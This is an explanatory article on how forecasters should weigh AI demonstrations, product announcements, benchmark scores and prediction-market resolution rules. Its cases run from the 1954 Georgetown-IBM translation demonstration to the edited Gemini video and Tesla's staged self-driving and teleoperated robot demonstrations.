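# AI demonstrations and announcements as evidence in forecasting

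## What an announcement claims and what a forecaster needs to know

An AI announcement is a public claim by a developer about what its system can do or when it will be available. Announcements include live demonstrations, recorded videos, product previews, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and reports of discoveries. Forecasters, who put probabilities on future events, use them as evidence about what AI can do now and how soon it will do more, usually before anyone outside the company has tried the system. People began forecasting from such announcements slightly before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, and an early case from machine translation shows most of what can go wrong.

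### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed English translations within seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), announced the first translation of Russian by an electronic "brain". The New York Times put the story on its front page. Léon Dostert, head of Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, had proposed the experiment. His colleague Paul Garvin wrote the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

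*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how the translation program worked. Its dictionary held 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, and each Russian item had at most two English equivalents. Codes attached to the items triggered six rules for choosing between the equivalents and determining whether to reverse the order of neighbouring words. The program did not classify words as nouns or verbs. For example, it translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" if the next ending was *-a* and as "coal" if it was *-ya*.

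The team had picked a little over sixty sentences. Most were short statements about organic chemistry that followed a handful of patterns, such as "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil" and "They produce starch out of potatoes". One or two dozen were general sentences on other subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Michael Zarechnak, a member of the Georgetown group, later pointed out that the sample contained no negatives, questions or compound sentences. Journalists preferred the general sentences to the chemistry, but according to Hutchins, the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for the general ones, so the most impressive results were the least likely to carry over to new text.

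Nobody hid how small the demonstration was. The newspapers reported the 250 words and six rules, and Dostert himself called it a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. He added that one could not yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. He forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence", machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages, and he estimated that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words. The press coverage left out some of these qualifications. According to one of the reports Hutchins collected in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating all languages within a few years.

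Dostert wanted money for further research, and the Central Intelligence Agency, paying through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The new project team studied the coding of the 1954 program for a few months and then abandoned it.

Ten years after the demonstration, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding the work. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as using an algorithm to turn machine-readable text into useful text, with no human translating or editing. It concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine in this sense, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed human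 editors to repair the text. The edited version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation. The committee called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

To make the point, its members printed eleven sentences that they attributed to the 1954 experiment beside the output of four newer systems on a Russian article about space biology, and remarked that the older samples were more readable. Hutchins objects that the comparison with full-scale systems is unfair, because the 1954 system was a showcase designed for a small range of sentences. (He also found none of the eleven in the press reports or in Garvin's published list, and suspects they came from a later showing.) He is right that the comparison cannot rank the systems, but it does show that anyone who had judged the state of the art by the 1954 output would have seen quality appear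 to fall as the tasks became realistic, although researchers had learned a good deal in between.

### Five claims in one announcement

A reader of the 1954 newspapers could have concluded any of five things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the system had done this once, that it did so repeatedly, that it did so on tasks its developers had not chosen, that people could obtain it, and that it did useful work at an acceptable cost.

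To establish that a system did something once, a forecaster needs a record of the run and a reason to rule out a hidden human operator or a stored answer. The evidence in the Georgetown case is strong because Sheridan published the program's flowcharts, Garvin published much of its dictionary, and Hutchins could trace a sentence through the rules, entry by entry, to the English that the journalists saw.

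To judge how reliably a system can repeat a result, a forecaster needs a count of all the attempts, including failures. This hardly mattered in 1954, because a program made of fixed rules gives the same output for the same card every time. A present-day language model can answer the same request well once and badly the next time, so a single success sets only a weak limit on how often it fails. Even an unbroken run of successes leaves some doubt, since a system that fails one time in seven has about a 5 percent chance of completing twenty independent attempts without a failure.

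Only tests on tasks chosen by other people can show whether the ability extends to those people's tasks. The best evidence is an independent replication, a repeat of the claimed result by people whom the developer neither employs nor directs. As far as the published accounts show, no outsider supplied a sentence for the program in 1954. At a conference in Teddington, England, in 1961, a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to found her own company, showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda* and refused every request to try another Russian text. Hutchins regards that case as clear deception. The space biology article shows how unselected text can cause trouble even without deception. In a list of seeds used in the experiments, two of the four programs printed "onion/bow", because the Russian word has both meanings and the programs could not choose between them.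 Garvin had left nearly all such problems out of his dictionary.

Availability means who can use the system, on what terms and from what date. IBM at first rented out the 701 computer for $15,000 a month, when the world had only about 100 general-purpose computers. By the mid-1960s the US Air Force was running a machine translation service for government readers, so machine translation was available in a sense, though the service also used human editors.

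The usefulness of machine translation depends on the alternatives, and a machine of the same quality would have been more useful in a country short of translators. ALPAC drew on a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research, which compared readers' accuracy, speed and comprehension on the same Russian documents in human translation, raw machine output and edited machine output. In physics, readers of the raw output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of the human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing cut those gaps to 3, 11 and 13 percent. In the earth sciences, editing only narrowed the comprehension gap from 25 percent to 23. The Air Force's machine translation service took an average of 109 days per document, while a government bureau that supplied human translations guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Human translators were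 also plentiful. About 500 were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

"Delivered capability" means what users can get the available system to do repeatedly, at a stated cost and with stated human help. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar but coarser distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction. They separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widespread products and when it has measurable effects on society. They observe that two forecasters who give dates decades apart may both be right because they are predicting different stages.

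### Kinds of announcement

A demonstration shows a system at work, live or recorded, under conditions the presenter chooses. On its own, it is evidence that the system did something once. A product preview announces a system that the public cannot yet use, or can use only in part, so it also includes a promise about availability. A launch-day score is a benchmark result published with a model's announcement, usually by the developer. It covers many tasks rather than one, so it is better evidence that the system can succeed repeatedly, but the developer has normally run the test.

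The launch of a new benchmark introduces a set of tasks, and current systems often fail most of them. Readers tend to take the low first scores as showing what AI cannot do. A claim of discovery is a report that a system has found something new, such as a proof or a drug candidate. Specialists can often check the result without access to the system, but a correct result doesn't show how much of the work the system did and how much its users did.

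The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory handling and allowed retries. The same model can score differently with a different harness. Scores also depend on how much computing the model uses. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares published scores for GPT-5.4 at two levels of computing effort. The model's science score, relative to what its coding score would predict, rose by 7.8 percentage points.

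A held-out test uses items the developer has not seen, like a driving test on a route the learner has not rehearsed. This matters for language models because test questions can end up in the huge collections of text developers train the models on, and Sarma and colleagues note evidence of this across widely used benchmarks.

Selection means showing or reporting only the best of several attempts, tasks or settings. It can make a system look much more reliable than it is. A video needs only one success, and a system that succeeds one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries.

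A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting probability. When a builder promises a kitchen in six weeks, the homeowner should ask how long the last twenty kitchens took. The same check is useful for promised release dates, because software often comes out later than announced.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change that starting probability. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If 90 percent of colleagues arrive with a wet umbrella on rainy mornings and 3 percent do on dry ones, a wet umbrella has a ratio of 30 in favour of rain, which makes it strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of developers with a reliable system would release an impressive video, and that 60 percent of developers with an unreliable system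 would too. The video then has a ratio of 1.5 in favour of reliability, so it is weak evidence, however impressive it looks.

### Why forecasters use announcements anyway

A forecaster who waits for outside tests can easily get them after a competitor has overtaken the model being tested. Amin, who compiled published scores for 34 models from ten developers, says that developers report most scores for leading models themselves and that independent verification follows weeks to months after release, though Amin did not measure that interval. Even a few weeks is long at the current pace. Sarma and colleagues count four major models from four developers in the 25 days between 17 November and 11 December 2025, each briefly at the top of the benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues also report that prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of future events, often shift towards earlier dates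 for human-level AI soon after a major release.

A developer's announcement may be the only evidence about a system it has not released. OpenAI published scores for its o3 model in December 2024, months before the public could use it. Forecasters in the interval had to give those scores some weight, because ignoring them would have meant assuming that OpenAI's claim carried no information.

A forecaster can credit a capability that is absent or deny one that is present. People made both errors about the 1954 demonstration. Hutchins judges that US agencies trusted the optimistic predictions too readily and funded the research too freely. Rival research groups made the opposite error when they complained that the machine must have retrieved whole sentences from memory. Its dictionary held stems and endings, and the program assembled the English by rule. Hutchins accepts the complaint for the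 general sentences, whose dictionary entries were included only for the demonstration, but only partly for the chemistry sentences, because the same rules could have handled others with the same patterns.

A forecaster could reject Dostert's forecast and still think the goal achievable. ALPAC thought a sudden success very unlikely but conceded that nobody could rule it out. Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the committee consulted, agreed that machine translation was then of no use without human editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. He called the date "anybody's guess". Free online services now translate text automatically in seconds. Dostert's estimate of three to five years was wrong, but a reader in 1966 would also have been wrong to take the committee's "none is in immediate prospect" to mean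 "never".

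## Deciding what event the forecast is about

Dostert did not say how anyone should check his forecast. The US Air Force's machine translation service relied on human editors, so people who agreed about what the machines did could still have disagreed about whether the forecast had come true. Forecasting sites try to prevent such disputes with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. Once the event has happened or the deadline has passed, a judge applies the rules and "resolves" the question, for example as yes, no or a date.

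The resolution criteria determine how much an announcement should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 50 percent chance of having a system that can do a certain job by the end of the year. The forecaster thinks the company is 80 percent likely to announce success if it has the system, and 10 percent likely if it does not. The chance of an announcement is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45 percent. An announcement would settle the question "Will the company announce such a system?" and raise that forecast to 100 percent. It would only be evidence on the question "Can the system do the job?", and would raise that forecast from 50 percent to 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or about 89 percent. A forecast that customers can use the system to do the job should be lower still, because the company may not release it.

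The choice of event can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with a fixed definition, rewording the question shifted the estimates by ten to fifteen years. Better definitions would not end the disagreement, since people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still reach very different dates.

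### Questions that a company's statement settles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, but it has no universally accepted definition. Some prediction markets avoid this problem by asking only whether a company will claim to have it. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a market offered through a cryptocurrency wallet, pays out if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and the rules name OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome. Although the title uses the word "achieve", the event is an announcement, and in April 2026 the price implied a 44 percent chance of it.

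Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* has stricter rules about wording. The company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" do not count. At least two news organisations on a list must have covered the company's profile or finances. The system does not have to be tested, so a well-publicised start-up could settle the market by calling an ordinary chatbot AGI in a press release. A far better system would not count if the laboratory that built it avoided the term. One set of prices implied a 71 percent chance of a qualifying announcement before 2030. That figure depends on marketing, legal advice and the number of companies that might make the claim, as well as on technology.

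Companies have so far been more cautious about claiming AGI than these prices might suggest. On Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users earn points instead of money, the question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved No. So did a question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. Both questions were about what companies would claim, so the results don't measure what the systems could do.

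A company may also make the claim for reasons that have little to do with its technology. Traders faced this problem on *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, a question on the play-money market Manifold. One cited an article suggesting that OpenAI executives might hint at AGI to get out of a contract, and argued that such a hint should not count. Another feared that the clause about hints would make it count anyway. The market's creator had deleted their account, and a trader asked how to reach whoever would now resolve the question.

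The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any national government would declare by 31 July 2026 that AGI had been achieved in its country. A US official saying "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would count, but a company's own announcement would not. An announcement from OpenAI would still be evidence, because officials might repeat it, but a forecaster would have to estimate separately how likely that was.

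### "Devised, tested, and publicly announced"

Two long-running Metaculus questions combine tests of ability with a role for the developer's word. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, asked for the date of the first system that could pass a set of tests well within reach of a typical college graduate. An earlier version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, lists four of them. A single system must:

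- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chat programs
- score at least 90 percent on a set of Winograd schemas, short sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
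- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question can resolve on a direct demonstration or on a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system meets the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle disputes by vote. The resolution date is the day a talk, press release, paper or other public report first describes the system and its abilities.

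Here, a developer's statement can settle the question without anyone running the tests, but only if someone judges it credible. The SAT condition may have to be settled this way, because outsiders cannot count the exams in a company's training data. A company that trains on a large part of the web may not know the number either.

The resolution date could also be a poor guide to when useful AI arrives. All four tests are short, so a system might pass them and still be unable to handle a project that takes an office worker weeks. Conversely, a very capable chatbot could fail the Turing test because its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests in a way that no person would, and no company has to build a version that hides this. The contest behind the first criterion, the Loebner Prize, has also caused trouble. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal …?* (2021)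 resolved as "Ambiguous". The AGI question requires only a test of the same type, not the medal, but someone still has to hold the test or vouch for the result.

The second question is about the first "general AI system", without the qualifier "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies an earlier wording of that question's criteria. Under that wording, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Finally, it must average 90 percent on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems.

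This question requires harder abilities than the weaker question, but its standard of proof is in some ways easier to meet. One successful demonstration each is enough for the conversation and the model car, although the criteria also include the word "reliably". A developer could fail the model car task nineteen times and then film a successful twentieth attempt. Selective reporting is harder on the programming test, because only the system's first answer to each problem counts. The question can be resolved by a demonstration, a statement from the developers or a majority vote of a special committee, whichever comes first.

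Readers of the headline date may not have these details in mind. At one point in 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger one. Part of that three-year gap presumably reflects the stronger question's robot requirement, so the gap is not simply the time between two levels of intelligence. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76 percent chance on the stronger question resolving because of a system that the market's creator would not call AGI. The market was tiny, so the figure shows little more than that some people have this worry.

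### What counts as a release

Definitions of "release" vary, even though the word seems easier to define than "AGI". In March 2026 a data leak revealed Claude Mythos, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, and the company confirmed that it was testing the model with early-access users. The question *Claude Mythos released by…?* on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency prediction market, required the model to be "launched and publicly accessible". An open beta or a waitlist that anyone could join would count, but private testing would not, and Anthropic had to announce the public access. The leak and the confirmation were good evidence that the model existed, but neither could settle the market.

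Kalshi, another prediction exchange, had a looser rule on access. According to ClearMarket, which collects prediction market rules, Kalshi excluded closed betas but would count a release limited to "a high-cost subscription tier". Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* has the same wording, and it lists OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome, although Anthropic makes the model. A trader who noticed the mistake would have had to guess how the exchange would handle it.

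The model's name also mattered. According to the description of a follow-up market on Orrery, a site that displays Polymarket data, Anthropic released "the Mythos-class model Claude Fable 5" on 9 June 2026. The original Polymarket rules covered a model with another name if Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed that it was the leaked one. About a day after the release, the Polymarket contract for release by 9 June traded at 100 percent, so traders evidently expected it to pay out. Kalshi's rule required "a model called Mythos", and on a literal reading Fable does not qualify. The follow-up market accepts any model that Anthropic officially describes as "Mythos-class", which removes the problem with names but makes the result depend on Anthropic's choice of label.

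A release can also happen in stages. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's statement of 3 September that the model was "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations" and would reach paying ChatGPT users over the coming days. News reports could fairly call 3 September the release date, but under Polymarket's rule for Mythos, a similar rollout would count only from the day the public got access. The gap is small here, but it would decide a contract whose deadline fell between the two dates. A later Polymarket question, on GPT-5.6, no longer strictly required a public announcement by the developer. It also counted cheaper and specialised versions of the model, so a forecaster who considered only the full flagship could have lost when a "mini" version came out.

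### Scores and risk levels that developers publish

A question that seems to be about technology can depend on what a company says. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, invited forecasts for 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants were early in their careers. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI.

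Four questions were about the risk levels in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated its own models low, medium, high or critical in several areas.

| Risk area | Change in OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI removed the category |
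| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The wording of the threshold helps explain the miss in the second row. A model counted as high risk if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or gave people with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many forecasters argued that novel threats would be hard for a model, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they gave too little weight to the second condition, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met. When either of two conditions is enough, the forecast has to be at least as high as the probability of the more likely one.

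However, these questions resolved according to OpenAI's classification. A company might raise a rating as a precaution, before it has firm evidence that the model crosses the threshold, or delay a rating that would bring costs. The Yes for chemical and biological risk is therefore weaker evidence about what novices could do than a controlled trial would be. Epoch AI does mention separate research in which expert forecasters and biologists also underestimated how much AI would help.

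The persuasion question lapsed because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025, so forecasters who had given 5 percent and those who had given 90 percent never learned who was right. The question writers could have specified that the 2023 definitions would apply even if OpenAI changed its framework, but they would then have needed someone else to rate the models, since OpenAI would no longer be publishing a rating.

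How a benchmark question resolves depends on somebody publishing a score. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and the best score when the survey opened was 35 percent. The median forecast was 62 percent and the outcome was 82 percent. The same forecasters came within a point on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so they were not simply pessimistic about benchmarks. Many of them argued that developers would avoid reporting a high Cybench score because it would look like a capacity for cyberattacks and bring scrutiny. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that they overrated this reluctance, and that some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Both explanations are guesses based on the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave, and nobody measured how willing developers were to report.

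Two other results depended on which scores had been published and when. RE-Bench measures performance on open-ended machine learning problems, on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. The forecast was 1.1 and the question resolved at 1.13, but that score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better if someone had tested them. "The highest AI score" therefore meant the highest score among tested models. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, Epoch AI changed the outcome from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its analysis. A question with a threshold of 70 percent would have switched from no to yes, so the criteria should include a date after which corrections no longer count.

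### Milestones that a company sets for itself

A company can also define a milestone, measure its own progress and announce that it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that, by the company's own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

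Those two statements are compatible, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. But they show why the wording of a forecast question matters. OpenAI clearly did declare the milestone met by the end of September, while the evidence on whether a system could do such work unaided was, if anything, negative. The declaration is still informative, because OpenAI can see failed runs and unreleased systems that outsiders cannot, and it published a definition that others can compare with its figures. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and without an outside judge, OpenAI will again decide whether it has succeeded.

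In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an agreement under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it. With such a panel, OpenAI's declaration is evidence about the panel's verdict but doesn't settle whether AGI has been reached. However, the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, and the two companies can renegotiate the contract. Anyone forecasting the verdict needs to check which terms are in force, and the question needs a rule for how it resolves if the companies drop the panel.

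### Rewriting a loose question

Forecasters increasingly have to write their own criteria. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, so people can get a forecast on almost any question they care to write instead of relying on the few that markets offer. A natural one would be "Will OpenAI have an automated AI researcher by March 2028?" As it stands, OpenAI could settle it with a blog post. A stricter version might read:

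> Will OpenAI release, by 31 March 2028, a system that completes at least 32 of 40 unpublished machine learning research tasks in an independent test? Each task must take an experienced researcher two to five working days. The system gets one attempt per task, and a person may spend up to 30 minutes per task answering its questions. Any paying customer must be able to use it, and an attempt may cost at most $500 at list price. An evaluation group that OpenAI neither employs nor pays must write the tasks, grade the attempts and publish the results by 30 September 2028. If no group does so, the question resolves as ambiguous.

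If the forecast names OpenAI's system, it doesn't count a rival system that achieves the result first. People may also disagree about the harness, the software around the model. If the evaluators write a better harness than the one OpenAI sells, the judge has to decide whether the result still counts as one from OpenAI's system.

Preparing the tasks takes the most time. At least one researcher has to complete each task to confirm that it takes two to five days, which adds up to 80 to 200 working days for the set. The evaluators also have to keep the tasks secret until the test.

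Chance affects whether a system reaches a threshold of 32 successes in 40 tasks. If the tasks are independent, a system that succeeds 80 percent of the time in the long run has about a 59 percent chance of reaching 32. One that succeeds 70 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance. A larger set of tasks would distinguish the two systems better but take longer to prepare.

The allowance for human help is the hardest part to enforce. In thirty minutes of answering questions, a person might clarify an instruction or might supply the idea that solves the problem. A ban on help would be easier to enforce, but it would exclude the kind of supervised work that OpenAI's definition of an intern describes.

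If the question requires public access, it can't resolve yes while OpenAI keeps the system to itself. It could resolve no even though the system exists and works, if OpenAI considers it too dangerous to sell. The cost limit has a similar effect. Willison gives a price of $50 per million output tokens (word fragments) for GPT-6 Astra, so $500 buys ten million output tokens if none of the money is spent on input. A price cut could change the answer from no to yes without any improvement in the system.

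An outside judge removes OpenAI's control over the verdict but may be slow or never run the test. The question therefore has separate dates for the release and the results, and the answer may come six months after the deadline. Resolving the question as no if nobody runs the test would avoid what happened to the persuasion question, but it would reward forecasters for predicting that nobody would run it.

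Each condition also makes a yes less likely. The strict version adds six conditions to the loose one: the tasks, the success rate, the limit on help, the access, the cost and the outside judge. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is about 53 percent. Someone with a high opinion of the technology can therefore still give a low forecast on the strict question.

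A forecaster can show this by also forecasting whether OpenAI will announce by 31 March 2028 that it has an automated AI researcher. This question is simpler because it resolves within a day of the announcement and needs no evaluators. Giving 60 percent to the announcement and 20 percent to the strict version implies at least a 40 percent chance that OpenAI will make the claim without a system passing the test.

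## Checking a demonstration

Because the presenter sets the conditions of a demonstration, a forecaster first needs to establish whether it was live and unedited, whether a person operated or helped the system, who chose the task, how many attempts the presenter made, and what happens when someone varies the task. Documents that the company published the same day often show whether the demonstration was edited, while varying the task usually requires access to the system.

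### Editing

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which a person talks, draws and handles objects while Gemini comments aloud, apparently in real time. Google's team had actually given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Someone who saw only the video could reasonably have concluded that the model followed live video and speech at the pace of conversation.

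| Scene | What the viewer saw | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out the material after hearing about a squeak | Showed a still of the duck, then typed that it squeaks when squeezed |
| Cups and balls | Gemini follows a ball under moving cups | Told the model where the ball was and showed stills representing the swaps |
| World map | Gemini invents a game of guessing countries | Typed the rules of the game, with examples of a right and a wrong answer |
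| Hand gestures | Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors | Showed three stills together and added "Hint: it's a game" |

Google itself published the evidence in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog that gave the stills and prompts on 6 December, the day the video came out. The post also included a mistake by Gemini, which described a person knocking on a wooden door when the team showed it the fist on its own. The description under the video disclosed that responses had been sped up, but viewers had to read the blog post to learn about the stills and typed hints.

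Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video on stage a few days later. Fortune (2023) quotes her as saying that it was "completely real", as were all the prompts and responses, and that Google had only shortened parts. This is hard to reconcile with the map scene, where the person in the video asks for a game idea but the typed prompt already contained the game. Still, the model did answer questions about pictures, produce clues, and judge from stills whether the person was pointing at the right country. The Decoder (2023) called this unsurprising, because OpenAI's GPT-4 could already interpret images. The video was therefore good evidence that Google had roughly caught up with OpenAI, but not that its model could hold a live conversation.

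Concluding that live conversation was far away would also have been a mistake. In March 2025, fifteen months after the video, Google began releasing a feature that lets users share their phone's camera with Gemini, and by late May it had extended the feature to all Android and iPhone users (9to5Google, 2025). Google's *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing* suggests pointing the phone at a messy drawer and asking how to sort it.

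### Remote operation and other human help

A demonstration in front of a live audience can't be edited, but the audience can't see an operator in another room. At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots walked among the guests, danced and served drinks. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed that Optimus would be able to babysit, mow the lawn and fetch groceries (Deseret News, 2024).

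Some guests asked how the robots worked. Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'* quotes posts by one of them, Robert Scoble, saying that a human was assisting remotely and that an engineer had told him AI controlled the walking. Fortune (2025) reports that one robot answered a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human." Within days, The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the event, who said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions but that the robots had walked without outside control.

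None of this evidence is strong alone. Scoble had the engineer's account second-hand, the reply may have come from the operator, and nobody can question unnamed sources. But the accounts agree that the walking was autonomous and much of the rest was not. They don't establish how much the operators did, which could have ranged from supplying the conversation to guiding each hand.

A demonstration run by a remote operator still provides some evidence about the robot's hardware. If a person can pour a drink by controlling the robot, its arms, hands and sensors are good enough for pouring drinks, but it still needs software that can do the operator's part. A forecaster can therefore raise a forecast about the hardware after such a demonstration, but should hardly change one about autonomy.

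Boston Dynamics disclosed this kind of help when it showed its humanoid robot Atlas at the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2026. The robot got up from the floor, walked around the stage and waved. The Associated Press reported that an engineer was controlling it remotely, and that the company's Zachary Jackowski said Atlas would move on its own in actual use. The audience could treat the demonstration as evidence of the robot's balance and joints, but needed other evidence about its autonomy.

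Without such disclosure, people have to guess from small signs. In December 2025, a video from a Tesla event in Miami showed an Optimus robot raising both hands to its head and falling over backwards. Many viewers thought the robot was copying a remote operator taking off a virtual reality headset. They may have been right, but Fortune notes that Tesla has trained its robots with workers wearing headsets and motion-capture suits, so software that had learned from those recordings might conceivably produce the same gesture. Two months earlier, Musk had described a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". That claim is specific enough for someone to prove wrong, which makes it more useful than no statement, but it came from the seller.

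### Who chose the task

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through side streets, along a highway and into a parking space. A man sits in the driver's seat without touching the wheel. According to a caption, he is there only for legal reasons and "The car is driving itself." *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) describes how heavily Tesla promoted the video, which Musk shared with the words "no human input at all".

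A lawsuit over a fatal crash revealed how Tesla had prepared its self-driving video. In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that his team had chosen the route in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, and had used a three-dimensional map of it, according to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report. When the video was made, customers' cars could not stop at a red light by themselves. The New York Times had reported the mapping in 2021 from anonymous sources, but Elluswamy's account was much stronger evidence because he was a named participant testifying in a legal case. His testimony became public more than six years after the video.

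A demonstration can fairly use a map made in advance if the product will use one too. Waymo maps the areas where its driverless taxis operate and offers rides only there, so a successful trip on a mapped road is relevant to what its customers get. Tesla, however, was selling cars that people would drive on roads without such maps. A journalist would have learned more by asking the car to go to a different address than by watching the video.

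Elluswamy said the team meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers had. The Drive reports that Musk had likewise told staff the message would be about what the car would be able to do in future, but the caption was in the present tense. The video was some evidence for the claim about the future, since it showed that Tesla's engineers could get a car through one difficult route, but it did not show how much work the next route would take.

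### How many attempts

Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*, a copy of a report in The Register, says that Tesla's team also needed several takes to get a run without human intervention. Drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside.

A rough measure of the failure rate was available long before the testimony. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, when the software stops driving or the driver takes over. For 2016, Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or about one every three miles. If they occurred at random at that rate, a ten-mile drive would have had about a 4 percent chance of finishing without one. The rate is an average over all the test driving Tesla reported that year and may differ from the rate on the filmed route, but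 it suggests why the team needed several takes.

A low success rate does little to prevent a good video. Suppose that a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success, which is all a recording needs, is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

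If a system succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, the chance that 40 attempts all fail is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. A presenter who records 40 attempts therefore has about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one usable recording.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 87% |
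| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

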